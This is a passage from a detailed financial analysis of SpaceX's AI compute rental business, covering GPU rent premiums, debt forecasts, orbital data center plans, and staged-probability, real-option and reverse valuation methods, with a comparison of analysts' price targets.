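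The evidence from 2026 fits the defenders' account better. CoreWeave raised its prices by about 25% in July and another 10% later in the quarter, and charged 30% to 50% more for older GPUs than in the second quarter, according to Global Data Center Hub. Sellers could not have raised prices like this if Nvidia's money were the main source of demand. The $4.4 billion of sales in the example is also only 4% of Nvidia's revenue in its latest quarter. The $500 billion plan is large enough to change this, although most of the money would come from outside investors, who have their own reasons to check that tenants can pay.

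The arrangements still make a downturn worse. If AI developers cut their spending, Nvidia would sell fewer chips, its stakes in CoreWeave and OpenAI would lose value, and it might have to buy capacity that nobody else wanted. It would then be less able to support its customers when they most needed it. Its $6.3 billion guarantee equals only 5% of CoreWeave's backlog, so it would not replace the revenue from a large customer for long.

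An investor can track the share of a chip maker's sales that the chip maker helps to finance. If that share rises while GPU rents fall, it would be a strong warning that financing has begun to replace demand.

### SpaceX's cash and forecast borrowing

SpaceX's customers, by contrast, can leave within months. It therefore has little to lose if one defaults, but it also has few committed payments to offer lenders as security, so lenders have to rely on the company as a whole.

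SpaceX is much stronger than CoreWeave. Its June share sale raised about $75 billion at the expected price. In the third quarter, the segment that includes Starlink earned an operating profit of $2.37 billion on revenue of $5.25 billion, and SpaceX as a whole made a net profit of $4.4 billion, Gerut reported. That net profit was $1.6 billion more than the company-wide operating profit, so a good part of it came from outside SpaceX's ordinary business and may not recur.

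SpaceX is spending this money quickly. Its capital expenditure was $19.6 billion in the third quarter, which would use up the proceeds of the share sale in less than a year if the company had no other cash coming in. Analysts expect spending to grow much further:

| Analysts' forecasts for SpaceX | Starting point | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Total capital expenditure | about $70 billion in 2026 | $197.4 billion in 2028 |
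| Starlink segment's capital expenditure | $4.2 billion in 2025 | $22.8 billion in 2028 |
| Debt | $50.7 billion in 2025 | $350 billion in 2029 |

These are averages of analysts' estimates collected by Visible Alpha, a research service owned by S&P Global. SpaceX gave no full-year spending forecast with its third-quarter results, so the figures for 2028 and 2029 are very uncertain.

Interest on $350 billion of debt would be $21 billion a year at 6%, or $27.7 billion at CoreWeave's average rate of 7.9%. The Starlink segment's third-quarter profit, annualized, is $9.5 billion, less than half of either amount. That profit nearly doubled in a year and may well keep growing, but the segment will also need more of its own money if its capital expenditure reaches $22.8 billion. Most of the interest would therefore have to come from the AI business or from more borrowing.

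The $350 billion of debt would still be only about a fifth of the value of SpaceX's shares at the July valuation of $1.8 trillion, whereas CoreWeave's debt in November was about twice the value of its shares. SpaceX could sell new shares to repay lenders, as long as investors kept valuing it so highly. A fall in GPU rents would make that harder, because it would reduce both the share price and the income that pays the interest.

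SpaceX has not yet borrowed most of this money, and it can still buy fewer chips if rents fall in 2027. If rents fall in 2029, after it has borrowed for the expansion, it will have less choice and would owe the same interest on chips that earned less.

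## How to value plans that are years from earning money

Anthropic and Google pay SpaceX every month, but much of the future SpaceX describes to investors involves businesses that don't exist yet. With no customers or prices to start from, an investor has to estimate what each business would be worth if it succeeded, how likely it is to succeed, and when.

### What SpaceX plans to build

The plan closest to compute rental is to put data centers in orbit. A solar panel in the right orbit gets sunlight almost all the time and can produce more than five times as much energy as one of the same size on the ground, according to SpaceX's June prospectus. SpaceX expects to launch its first computing satellites as early as 2028 and eventually wants to add 100 gigawatts of computing a year. That would require launching about a million metric tons to orbit annually. SpaceX launched about 7,400 tons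 between its founding in 2002 and March 2026.

Free sunlight in orbit would save only about 14 cents per GPU-hour, the electricity portion of a Blackwell GPU's $2.79 hourly break-even price. SpaceX is aiming for 100 kilowatts of computing per ton of satellite, so a GPU that draws 1.8 kilowatts would account for 18 kilograms. At the first Falcon 9's $2,700 per kilogram, launching it would cost about $49,000, or $1.46 per GPU-hour over five years at a 10% return. SpaceX wants its Starship rocket to cut the historical average of $18,500 per kilogram by 99%. Launch would then cost 10 cents per GPU-hour, which would still cancel most of the saving on electricity. A stronger reason to go to orbit is to avoid waiting years for a grid connection.

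Terafab is a plan to make chips with Tesla and Intel. It aims eventually to produce a terawatt of computing hardware a year, about 50 times the capacity that Nvidia's data-center sales might supply in its next fiscal year. In June, the partners had not agreed on a budget or timetable for any specific project. By August, SpaceX and Tesla planned to spend an initial $16.8 billion on a plant in Grimes County, Texas, according to Evertiq's *SpaceX, Tesla to initially spend $16.8 billion on Texas chip plant* (2026). Jin (2026) reported in *Началось строительство гигантского Terafab* that the total could reach $119 billion. Workers had poured the first foundations by late September, according to Jin (2026) in *Крупнейший в мире завод по производству чипов Terafab*.

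SpaceX's most distant plans include carrying passengers and cargo to Mars, building factories on the Moon and mining asteroids. The company acknowledged in its prospectus that most of these industries "do not exist today".

Musk's pay depends partly on these plans. He will receive a billion shares, worth $135 billion at the expected offering price, if SpaceX both reaches a series of market values and establishes a permanent Mars colony of at least a million people. Another 302 million shares require both further market values and data centers beyond Earth that can deliver 100 terawatts of computing a year. That is 1,000 times the orbital goal in the prospectus and about five times the power that humanity now uses. Musk can already vote all of these shares.

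### The $28.5 trillion market and the $1 trillion forecast

SpaceX estimates its total addressable market at $28.5 trillion, close to the yearly output of the United States. The estimate covers the yearly sales available to all companies in the businesses SpaceX wants to enter.

| Part of the claimed market | Size | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI applications for businesses | $22.7 trillion | 80% |
| AI infrastructure, including rental | $2.4 trillion | 8% |
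| Satellite internet and mobile service | $1.6 trillion | 6% |
| AI subscriptions and digital advertising | $1.4 trillion | 5% |
| Space services | $0.4 trillion | 1% |

The estimate is of little use in a valuation because the size of a market does not show how much of it SpaceX can win or what profit it would make. Four-fifths of the total is business applications, where Grok and Cursor compete with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and less than a tenth is AI infrastructure, the market where SpaceX is already succeeding.

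Musk's revenue forecast is more specific, but he keeps bringing its date forward. In August, he moved SpaceX's internal target of $1 trillion in yearly revenue from 2031 to 2030, according to *Elon Musk delivers ‘totally nuts’ plan for moon robots* (Gerut, 2026). Melissa Otto, head of research at Visible Alpha, called the target ambitious but possible if revenue kept accelerating. By October, Musk was aiming for 2028, according to *SpaceX Q3 revenue surges 161 pc to $14.58 billion* (Prokerala, 2026).

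The near-term part of the forecast is plausible. Bret Johnsen expects revenue of $33 billion to $37 billion in the first quarter of 2027, far above analysts' estimate of $22.2 billion. At that rate, annual revenue would be about $140 billion and would still have to grow sevenfold to reach $1 trillion.

Most of that growth would probably have to come from computing. At Musk's figure of $30 to $50 per watt, $1 trillion of revenue would take 20 to 33 gigawatts. At the five-year break-even price, a gigawatt brings in about $14 billion a year, so the same revenue would take about 74 gigawatts. The forecast therefore depends heavily on GPUs staying scarce.

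SpaceX told investors that many of its plans rely on "unproven technologies or technologies that do not exist" and may never be commercially viable. It also said the timeline for the 100-gigawatt goal might be impossible to determine. These warnings describe the plans accurately, though companies include such warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

### The orbital program in December 2026

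On November 25, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US regulator that licenses satellites, approved up to a million data-center satellites for SpaceX's orbital program, Starmind. SpaceX must have the first one in orbit by November 2033 and complete the constellation by November 2040, according to *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers* (Neenan, 2026).

In the license, the FCC accepted SpaceX's plan for avoiding space debris only below 600 kilometers, but SpaceX wants to put nearly all of the satellites higher (Canales, 2026, *Starmind*). The FCC also declined to judge whether orbital data centers could make money.

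Launch capacity is a bigger obstacle. By December, Starship had reached orbit twice, and regulators had approved or cleared about 145 launches a year from three sites. If each launch carried 100 tons of computing satellites, SpaceX could add 1.45 gigawatts a year, or about 1.5% of its goal. Musk said in August that Starship could fly at least once a day in about a year, which would require more approvals and a much more reliable rocket.

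Cooling is also difficult. A data center on the ground uses air or water to carry heat away from its chips, but a satellite in the vacuum of space has to radiate the heat from large panels. Technicians can't easily replace a broken chip in orbit. SpaceX plans to test its hardware thoroughly before launch and move work to other satellites when chips fail.

Nvidia has at least begun to design for these conditions. On December 1, it unveiled Kyber Galaxy, a version of its Vera Rubin computing platform that it redesigned with SpaceX for use in space (Jewett, 2026, *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX*). SpaceX will use it in the Starmind satellites, but other companies may be able to use it in their satellites too (Wall, 2026, *The heart of Starmind*). If they do, SpaceX's lasting advantage would have to come from building and launching satellites cheaply.

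Canales reviewed four independent cost models and found that computing in orbit would cost roughly one and a half to more than three times as much as on the ground. Multiplying the $2.79 break-even price by that range gives about $4.20 to more than $8.40 per GPU-hour. Canales once worked at Viasat, a satellite company that opposed the license, so the review may be somewhat biased, although the cost models come from others.

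At November's rent of about $11, orbital computing could be profitable even at the high end of that cost range. But if the scarcity premium fell to $1 by the end of 2028, as in the gradual decline described earlier, a Blackwell would rent for $3.79 and orbital computing would lose money even at the low end. The first satellites may therefore arrive just as high rents disappear. To make money, SpaceX would then need to cut its costs much further or the shortage would have to last a long time.

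### A probability for each stage

To value a plan like this, an investor can divide it into stages and estimate the chance of success at each one:

value today = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ × V / (1 + r)^T − C

Each p is the chance that a stage succeeds if the earlier ones have succeeded. V is what the business would be worth in year T, r is the required return, and C is the present value of the money SpaceX expects to spend on the business. The chances below are illustrative assumptions.

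| Stage | Chance, if earlier stages succeed | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Starship flies often and cheaply enough | 60% | 60% |
| Chips keep working and stay cool in orbit | 60% | 36% |
| Total cost falls to that of a data center on the ground | 50% | 18% |
| Customers rent the capacity at a good profit | 55% | 10% |

Every stage is more likely than not to succeed, or at worst an even bet, yet the whole plan has only a 10% chance. If success would create a business worth $1 trillion in ten years, and investors require a 12% return, the plan is worth

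0.10 × $1 trillion / 1.12¹⁰ = $32 billion

before the money SpaceX spends on it. If it spent $5 billion a year for the whole ten years, the present value of that spending would be $28 billion, leaving about $4 billion.

The answer changes a lot with the probability and the date:

| Chance of success | Worth $1 trillion in 5 years | In 10 years | In 15 years | In 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $28 billion | $16 billion | $9 billion | $5 billion |
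| 10% | $57 billion | $32 billion | $18 billion | $10 billion |
| 20% | $113 billion | $64 billion | $37 billion | $21 billion |
| 50% | $284 billion | $161 billion | $91 billion | $52 billion |

A delay of about six years reduces a plan's value as much as halving its chance of success, so a business on Mars adds almost nothing to a valuation, however large it might eventually be. Even a 1% chance of a $10 trillion business in 40 years is worth only about $1 billion today.

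Small errors in the stage estimates also compound. If each of the four chances is 10 percentage points higher, the overall chance rises from 10% to 19%. If each is 10 points lower, it falls to 4.5%. Two careful investors could therefore differ by a factor of about four on the overall chance while differing by only 20 points on each stage. The method is most useful for finding out which stage they disagree about.

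Investors can also count the same risk twice. The 12% return compensates them for waiting and for the risk that the whole economy does badly. If the 10% already includes the risk that the satellites might not work, raising the return to 25% for that same risk would wrongly cut the value from $32 billion to $11 billion.

### Paying for one stage at a time

The calculation so far assumes that SpaceX keeps spending whatever happens. In practice, it could launch a small fleet and build more only if the results were good. The right to continue or stop is called a *real option*, because it works like a financial option but applies to a real project. With one decision, its value is

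value today = −A + [p × max(S − K, 0) + (1 − p) × max(F − K, 0)] / (1 + r)^t

A is the cost of the trial and p is the chance of good results after t years. S is what the plan is worth at that time if the results are good, and F is what it is worth if they are bad. K is the cost of continuing. The "max" means the company continues only when the plan is worth more than K.

Suppose a trial costs $5 billion and takes three years, and continuing then costs $60 billion. The trial has a 25% chance of good results, after which the plan has a 40% chance of success. After bad results, it has no chance. The overall chance of success is still 10%, and success still creates a $1 trillion business in year ten.

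With good results, the plan is worth $181 billion in year three, or $121 billion after the cost of continuing. Discounting that to today, multiplying by the 25% chance of good results and subtracting the cost of the trial gives a value of about $16.5 billion. If SpaceX committed to the full cost from the start, the same plan would be worth minus $15.5 billion. The right to stop after the trial is worth the difference, $32 billion, and the plan makes sense only because of it.

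SpaceX has kept some of this flexibility. The FCC doesn't require SpaceX to post a bond that it could lose by not launching, so SpaceX can hold the Starmind license for years at little cost. SpaceX could also stop Terafab after the first $16.8 billion, about 14% of the possible total, though $16.8 billion is a lot to pay for a trial.

But the right to stop has value only if the company uses it. If SpaceX kept building after bad results half the time, the $16.5 billion in the example would shrink to about $0.5 billion. Musk has reasons to continue, because part of his award requires the space data centers and another part the Mars colony. He was also due to hold about 82% of the votes after the share sale, so other shareholders couldn't make him stop.

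A few early satellites can show whether the cooling works, but investors still won't know whether SpaceX could build a million of them cheaply or what a GPU will rent for in 2035. An investor who treats a successful demonstration as proof of the whole business would pay too much.

### Working back from the price

Applied to a single plan, reverse valuation gives the chance of success needed to justify X, the part of SpaceX's value today that depends on the plan:

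required chance = X × (1 + r)^T / V

Suppose $500 billion of SpaceX's value depended on orbital data centers, and investors required a 12% annual return. If success meant a business worth $1 trillion in ten years, the chance of success would have to be 155% to justify that value, which is impossible. Investors would have to expect either a much larger business or much earlier success. If the business would be worth $5 trillion in ten years, the required chance of success would be 31%.

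The same method can convert a valuation into the number of rocket launches needed to support it. A business that doesn't grow must produce $120 billion of free cash flow a year to be worth $1 trillion at a 12% return. If each orbital GPU earned 50 cents an hour after all costs, including replacements, SpaceX would need about 49 gigawatts of computing capacity in orbit to produce that much. Replacing a fifth of that capacity every year would take about 1,000 Starship launches carrying 100 tons each, seven times the number now approved or cleared. Investors can compare Starship's progress with that launch rate each year.

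Before the share sale, PitchBook's *SpaceX Initiation Report* (2026) used a related method, comparing SpaceX's price with its expected growth and with the prices of similar companies. It judged the shares "expensive but not irrational" at a $1.5 trillion valuation, as long as Starship entered commercial service roughly on schedule. It considered timing the main risk, which is reasonable because a three-year delay alone cuts the present value of a distant plan by 29% if investors require a 12% annual return.

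Reverse valuation can't show whether the required result is likely. Many combinations of size, date and probability fit the same price, so an optimist can nearly always find one that sounds acceptable. A comparison with other companies depends on their prices, which may also be too high.

### How rent can pay for the plans

Compute rental gives SpaceX cash without requiring it to sell new shares. Raising $35 billion at the offering price would take about 260 million shares, or 2% of the company, which is little to give up when the share price is high. Rent would matter more if the price fell sharply, because SpaceX could then fund its plans without selling a large part of itself cheaply.

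So far, rent does not cover the cost of expanding the rental business. Peers writes in *SpaceX Reports Lots of Red Ink and Makes Big Promises* that SpaceX used $16 billion of cash in the second quarter on revenue of $7.8 billion. Johnsen expects capital expenditure of $35 billion to $40 billion in the fourth quarter, about twice the third-quarter amount. Under the prospectus, SpaceX would also pay for Cursor with new shares, about 444 million at the offering price.

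The timing is also awkward, because rents are highest now and the orbital plan would need most of its money after 2028. SpaceX is spending today's profits on more ground-based chips instead of saving them for the plan. Those chips will help pay for satellites only if they still earn good rents several years from now.

Rental income also doesn't make a bad plan worthwhile. SpaceX could instead repay debt or return the cash to shareholders, so $5 billion spent on satellites costs shareholders $5 billion, whether the money came from rentals or elsewhere. An investor who counts the rental income in SpaceX's value must also subtract the cost of the plans it funds.

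### Rented chips and Grok

SpaceX can't train Grok on chips that Anthropic is renting. If each Blackwell rents for $11 an hour, using 100,000 of them for three months of training costs SpaceX about $2.4 billion in lost rent. By Chkaiban's estimate, Grok was earning less than half of that in a year, so training a better version makes financial sense only if it leads to much higher revenue later.

SpaceX said in its prospectus that it had enough capacity for both its tenants and its own models, and was training Grok-5 at Colossus II. Renting out Colossus 1 also conflicted less with SpaceX's own needs because, as Constantin reported, SpaceX had trouble using that site for Grok. The conflict grows with each new site that suits both uses.

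In November, SpaceX laid off about 60 people who worked on Grok Imagine, its image and video generator. They made up most of the team, according to The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*. Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*, linked the layoffs to compute rental, reporting that Musk had told engineers they could be fired for wasting GPUs and had warned that renting out chips might be more profitable than developing new AI.

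The layoffs don't prove that SpaceX rented out Grok Imagine's chips, since companies also close products that are losing to competitors. But high rents raise the return that every internal project must earn to justify keeping its chips, and an image generator with few paying users would struggle to earn it. Closing such a project is sensible if the rental income lasts.

SpaceX has not given up on its own models, but in August Musk reportedly told the staff of newly acquired Cursor that his AI company had "fallen behind" (Pearl, 2026, *Not 'Used to Losing'*). SpaceX needs a leading model to win much of the $22.7 trillion market for business applications, yet the chips it rents out help Anthropic and Google improve competing models. An investor should not assume that SpaceX will both earn the full rent on its chips and use them to catch up.

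### Orbital capacity in the same rental market

Satellites would compete with SpaceX's own data centers for tenants. Suppose SpaceX has 10 gigawatts on the ground and adds 5 in orbit, and the extra supply lowers GPU rent from $4.00 to $3.50 an hour. The new GPUs bring in $85 billion a year, but the older ones bring in $24 billion less. Valuing the two businesses separately at $4.00 would miss this loss. The satellites would cause less of it if competitors were about to add the same capacity anyway.

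The two businesses also depend on the same shortage. Orbital data centers are most attractive when companies can't get enough power on the ground, which is also when SpaceX can charge high rents in Memphis. If power became plentiful, rents would fall and the satellites would lose their main advantage. Terafab has a similar weakness, since owning a chip factory is most valuable when chips are hard to buy. These plans therefore offer little protection if the scarcity premium ends.

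### The record of Starlink and reusable rockets

Supporters of the distant plans can point out that SpaceX's best businesses once looked just as doubtful. The company first reached orbit in 2008, six years after its founding, and first landed a Falcon 9 booster in 2015. By March 2026, reused rockets had flown more than 540 of SpaceX's roughly 650 orbital launches. The company launched its first Starlink satellites in 2019 and began serving customers in 2020, and Starlink now earns most of the company's operating profit. An investor who gave no value to the plans for reusable rockets and Starlink would have missed most of what made SpaceX valuable.

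This record is evidence, but people study SpaceX's plans partly because its earlier ones worked. Iridium spent about $5 billion on a satellite phone network and went bankrupt in 1999, less than a year after starting service. Teledesic, backed by Bill Gates, planned to provide internet access from hundreds of satellites but stopped work in 2002. If ordinary companies had a 5% chance of success with each plan of this kind, one in 400 would succeed twice in a row by luck, and it would get more attention than the companies that failed.

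SpaceX has also missed targets. In 2017, Musk aimed to land two cargo ships on Mars in 2022, but none has landed yet. Such delays greatly reduce what a plan was worth at the start, even when SpaceX eventually succeeds.

Hundreds of successful landings are hard to explain by luck, so it makes sense to raise the estimated chances of the stages that resemble what SpaceX has already done. If its record justified a 90% chance for Starship instead of 60%, the orbital plan's overall chance would rise from 10% to 15%, and its value before spending from $32 billion to $48 billion. Experience with rockets is much weaker evidence that SpaceX can manufacture advanced chips, and it has little bearing on what customers will pay for a GPU-hour in the 2030s.

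## What rental income adds to SpaceX's valuation

At its break-even price of $2.79 an hour, the $70,000 GPU in the earlier example earns about $18,500 a year after running costs. Five years of that income, discounted at 10%, are worth $70,000, so buying the GPU does not change the company's value. SpaceX's rental business is worth more than its equipment only if customers pay a scarcity premium.

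### The value of a rental business

As a formula,

rental value = R + P₁H₁/(1 + r) + P₂H₂/(1 + r)² + … + PₙHₙ/(1 + r)ⁿ

R is the cost today of replacing the capacity in its present condition. P is the premium per GPU-hour in each year, H is the number of GPU-hours customers pay for in that year, and r is the required return. Capacity that SpaceX has yet to buy adds only its premium, because SpaceX must first spend what the equipment is worth. When P is negative, as it was for one-year H100 contracts in October 2025, the business is worth less than its equipment would cost to replace.

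Anthropic's and Google's full fees total $48 billion a year. If the premium is still 57% of Anthropic's fee and 76% of Google's, as estimated for the original contracts, it comes to roughly $29 billion a year, or about 60% of the total.

The other $19 billion is the break-even rent. A new GPU costs about 2.9 times its yearly break-even rent, so the rented equipment would cost about $55 billion new. R is somewhat lower, since some of the chips date from 2024.

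The value of the premium depends on how long it lasts. The table applies the three earlier scenarios to these two contracts, assuming their premium falls in the same proportion as the premium on a Blackwell. In the long-shortage scenario, the premium reaches zero at the end of 2031. The last column uses SpaceX's latest market value, $1.9 trillion according to El-Balad's *SPCX Stock* (2026).

| How long the premium lasts | Present value at 10% | Share of $1.9 trillion |
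|---|---|---|
| Committed payments only | $13 billion | 0.7% |
| Early end | $16 billion | 0.9% |
| Gradual decline | $28 billion | 1.5% |
| Long shortage | $69 billion | 3.6% |
| Three years at today's level | $72 billion | 3.8% |
| Forever at today's level | $289 billion | 15.2% |

At SpaceX's July value of $1.8 trillion, the last two percentages were 4% and 16%. Including the equipment, the rental business is worth about $83 billion if the premium declines gradually and $344 billion if it never ends. SpaceX has about 13.6 billion shares, so that is $6 to $25 per share, compared with a share price of about $140. Federal tax at 21% would reduce the premium's value by up to a fifth.

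The present contracts therefore can't justify more than a small part of the share price, even if both customers stay for years.

### How much growth the price would need

SpaceX is adding capacity quickly, and investors are paying for that growth too. Suppose it adds the 10 gigawatts Musk expects in 2027, spread evenly over the year, and rents all of it out at the market price, which starts at $11 an hour for a Blackwell.

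| Scenario | Value of the premium on 10 new gigawatts | New capacity needed to reach $1.9 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Early end | $95 billion | about 200 gigawatts |
| Gradual decline | $238 billion | about 80 gigawatts |
| Long shortage | $773 billion | about 25 gigawatts |
| Premium never ends | $3.8 trillion | about 5 gigawatts |

If the premium never ended, rental alone could justify twice the present share price. In the gradual decline, the most likely of the three scenarios, SpaceX would need about four times the capacity that Nvidia's data-center sales might equip in its next fiscal year. Even in the long shortage, it would need more than all of that capacity. Adding 25 gigawatts in a single year would also greatly ease the shortage.

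Delays would also reduce what rental income adds to SpaceX's valuation. *SpaceX Update* (Granda, 2026), a PitchBook report, examined 51 of the company's commitments. Of the 41 with a clear outcome, SpaceX eventually met 66% but only 17% on time, and the late ones were 2.2 years late on average. In the gradual decline, if the 10 gigawatts arrived two years late, the value of their premium would fall from $238 billion to about $6 billion. Most of the commitments in the report involve rockets and satellites, and SpaceX has been much more punctual with data centers, but even a few months' delay lowers the premium's value when rents are falling.

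### Adding Starlink, launches and the distant plans

Any part of SpaceX's valuation that rental income doesn't support has to come from its other businesses, and estimates of their value differ widely. Morningstar's *One Small Step for SpaceX, One Giant Leap of Faith for Investors* (Owens, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses cash flow forecasts to value Starlink and launches at about $40 a share, or $527 billion. Granda values the same two businesses at $1.5 trillion.

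Morningstar owns PitchBook, and its analysts used PitchBook's research to forecast these businesses, so the difference comes mostly from the method. Granda compares SpaceX with similar companies, using the ratio of each company's value to its revenue and adjusting for growth. At the median ratio, Starlink and launches are worth $482 billion, close to Morningstar's figure. Granda instead uses the 90th percentile, which gives $1.5 trillion, because Starlink's EBITDA is 63% of its revenue, a higher share than at any telecom or satellite company in the comparison.

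Starlink deserves a higher ratio than the median satellite company. But its annualized third-quarter operating profit is $9.5 billion, so even the lower estimate is 56 times its profit, and the higher one is 158 times.

The table combines these estimates with the rental figures. It assumes that SpaceX adds 5 gigawatts of new rental capacity in 2027, because 10 gigawatts would take about half of Nvidia's output. The orbital figures come from the earlier examples. The cautious case uses a 10% chance of success and lets SpaceX stop after a trial. The hopeful case uses a 20% chance of success, and its figure is before spending.

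| Part of SpaceX | Cautious | Hopeful |
|---|---|---|
| Starlink and launches | $527 billion | $1,500 billion |
| Rented equipment | $55 billion | $55 billion |
| Premium on present contracts | $28 billion | $69 billion |
| Premium on 5 new gigawatts | $119 billion | $386 billion |
| Cursor, at the price SpaceX agreed to pay | $60 billion | $60 billion |
| Orbital data centers | $17 billion | $64 billion |
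| Total | $806 billion | $2,134 billion |
| Market value minus total | $1,094 billion | −$234 billion |

Starlink accounts for almost three-quarters of the difference between the two totals. If Starlink and launches are worth $1.5 trillion, SpaceX is worth $1.78 trillion even with the cautious figure for everything else. If they are worth $527 billion, the total is only $1.16 trillion, even with the hopeful figures for the rest.

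On the cautious figures, $1.1 trillion of SpaceX's market value remains unexplained. To account for all of it, orbital data centers that would be worth $5 trillion in ten years would need about a 68% chance of success, at a 12% required return. The missing value could also come from Grok, which the table values at zero. That is generous for a business that has been losing money, but too low if SpaceX eventually builds a leading model.

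The table leaves out cash and debt. Owens and colleagues expected cash to exceed debt by about $6 a share after the offering. SpaceX has since spent much of that cash on chips, so adding the June cash to the value of December's equipment would count that money twice.

### Why published valuations differ

In June, before trading began, Owens and colleagues valued the shares at $63. Damodaran (2026) valued them at about $100 in *Revisiting the SpaceX Valuation*. The main investment banks published their price targets a month later. A price target is the price an analyst expects in about a year, so it should be somewhat higher than an estimate of today's value.

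| Valuation | Per share | Required return or multiple | Main growth assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owens and colleagues | $63 | 9.3% | 7% chance that orbital data centers succeed on a large scale |
| Damodaran | about $100 | 8.4%, falling to 8.25% | $160 billion of yearly AI revenue at a 25% operating margin |
| Goldman Sachs | $205 | not given | $474 billion of total revenue in 2030 |
| Morgan Stanley | $300 | about 25 times 2028 sales | $319 billion of total revenue in 2030 and $3.3 trillion in 2040 |

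Owens and colleagues value the AI business in three scenarios. They give a 7% chance that orbital data centers succeed on a large scale, which would make the business worth $1.37 trillion. They give a 50% chance of limited success, worth $284 billion, and a 43% chance of failure, which would cost SpaceX $82 billion. The average, weighted by probability, is $203 billion, or $16.50 a share. To raise the value per share from $63 to the $135 offering price, an investor would have to increase the chance of large-scale success to 77% and rule out failure.

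In the middle scenario, 2.4 gigawatts of compute in orbit earn $47 billion in 2035, or about $4.02 per GPU-hour. That is $1.23 above the five-year break-even price on the ground, so even this fairly skeptical valuation includes a premium in 2035, though a much smaller one than Google pays today.

Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, forecasts much higher AI profit than Morningstar does. He assumes a 25% margin on $160 billion of revenue, which gives $40 billion of yearly operating profit, compared with $19 billion in Morningstar's middle scenario for 2035. He first assumed half that revenue but a 45% margin, and cut the margin after reading about costs and competition in the prospectus. The rental contract with Anthropic plays a small part in his forecast. He expects it to raise revenue and profit in the near term, but warns that renting to Anthropic may conflict with competing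 against it.

The difference in required returns explains much of the rest. If cash flow grew 4% a year after the tenth year, the later cash flows would be worth about 36% more at Damodaran's rates than at Morningstar's. That could account for roughly half of the gap between $63 and $100. The choice of rate hardly affects the value of rental income, because three years of the present premium are worth $72 billion at 10% and $74 billion at 8.25%.

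New rental revenue has had little effect on Morningstar's fair value estimate for SpaceX. Owens and colleagues forecast AI revenue of $23 billion to $24 billion in 2027, half of what Anthropic and Google would pay at full fees. After the second-quarter results, Morningstar's *SpaceX Earnings* (2026) reported a sevenfold increase in revenue from AI services, led by rental, but kept the estimate at $62.

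That is defensible. If both customers left as soon as they could, SpaceX would collect about $18 billion from them in 2027, which is consistent with the forecast. If they stayed all year at full fees, the extra $30 billion would add only about $2 a share after running costs. Rental income would justify a much higher valuation only if it lasted for years or capacity grew several times over.

According to the Miami Herald and Evans (2026), in *SpaceX*, Goldman Sachs expects almost 50% more revenue in 2030 than Morgan Stanley does, but its target for SpaceX's stock is a third lower. Revenue in 2030 therefore can't explain the gap between the two targets, which Cabili (2026), in *Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley split on SpaceX stock by $1 trillion*, puts at more than $1 trillion in market value. Morgan Stanley's higher target owes more to the following decade, when it expects revenue to grow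 about 26% a year. That growth would bring revenue in 2040 to more than a tenth of today's US economic output.

Such growth needs a lot of outside money. According to Axios' *Why Wall Street is bullish on SpaceX* (2026), Morgan Stanley doesn't expect positive free cash flow before 2035 and estimates that SpaceX will need to raise an average of $84 billion a year from 2027 through 2034. That totals $672 billion, over a third of the present market value. Goldman Sachs expects SpaceX to need about $270 billion of debt by 2030 but to have positive free cash flow by the end of that year.

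Axios also points out that the same banks will earn fees from raising this money, which makes a "sell" rating costly for them. The average price target in early July was about $247, and 80% of the analysts recommended buying. Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies share offerings, told Fortune (2026) that the analysts seemed to set their targets by adding a large increase to the current price and staying close to one another. The Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley forecasts support part of that criticism, because the bank with the higher revenue forecast has the lower price target. Nearly all the other banks' targets lie between $200 and $255.

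### Is the market giving AI away?

In August, Adam Jonas of Morgan Stanley argued that Starlink and launches justified $127 of a $140 share price, so investors were paying almost nothing for AI. The Motley Fool's *Analyst to SpaceX Investors* (2026) reconstructed the calculation, valuing Starlink and launches at about $1.64 trillion, or 52 times their expected 2028 EBITDA. That left $162 billion for AI, or 1.7 times its expected 2028 EBITDA of $95.3 billion.

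The $162 billion for AI is only what remains after valuing Starlink and launches. With Morningstar's lower figure for those businesses, the same share price would leave almost $1.4 trillion for AI. Investors buy all the businesses together, so the share price alone can't show which split is right.

The 1.7 times figure is also misleading because EBITDA leaves out the cost of the chips. Analysts' forecasts imply that SpaceX will spend about $400 billion from 2026 through 2028, assuming 2027 spending falls halfway between the 2026 and 2028 levels. If $350 billion of that goes to AI and SpaceX spreads the cost over five years, yearly depreciation could reach $70 billion. That would leave about $25 billion of the $95 billion, before interest and tax.

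At $162 billion, investors would then be paying 6.5 times operating profit. That is still low for a growing business with lasting profits, but reasonable for one whose rents may soon fall. Jonas may be right that the market undervalues AI, but only if rents stay high.

### Comparing multiples

A *multiple* is a company's value divided by its revenue, EBITDA or profit. At the offering price, SpaceX was worth about 94 times its 2025 revenue, according to Owens and colleagues. The same multiple was 22 for Meta, 18 for Amazon, 17 for Tesla, 12 for Google and 4 for Microsoft when they went public. SpaceX's revenue has since grown so fast that a valuation of $1.9 trillion is about 33 times its annualized third-quarter revenue.

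Damodaran rejects the claim that SpaceX must be overpriced because its multiple is high. He argues that a young company's value depends on how large its markets become and how profitable it is in them, and that an investor who refuses to pay for growth will end up owning only mature companies. This reasoning is fair for Starlink but applies less well to compute rental, because revenue that rises with a temporary shortage can fall when the shortage ends.

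The next table shows how much the choice of multiple matters when applied to SpaceX's $48 billion of full yearly rental fees.

| Method | Multiple of revenue | Rental value |
|---|---|---|
| Formula, gradual decline | 1.7 | $83 billion |
| CoreWeave's value in November, including debt | 4.7 | $227 billion |
| Formula, permanent premium | 7.1 | $344 billion |
| Granda's median for AI infrastructure companies | 11.4 | $550 billion |
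| Granda's median after adjusting for growth | 73 | $3.5 trillion |

Applying CoreWeave's multiple gives a higher value than the gradual decline scenario, partly because CoreWeave's customers have signed much longer contracts and it has a large backlog still to deliver. SpaceX needs its customers to renew to justify that extra value.

The multiple of 73 comes from dividing each company's multiple by its growth rate, then multiplying by SpaceX's growth rate. Granda applied it to estimated 2026 AI infrastructure revenue of $16.3 billion, which gave $1.2 trillion. SpaceX's rental revenue grew so fast because it started near zero and two very large customers arrived within a month. It can't repeat that growth rate from a base of $48 billion, so the adjustment treats the start of a contract as a lasting trend.

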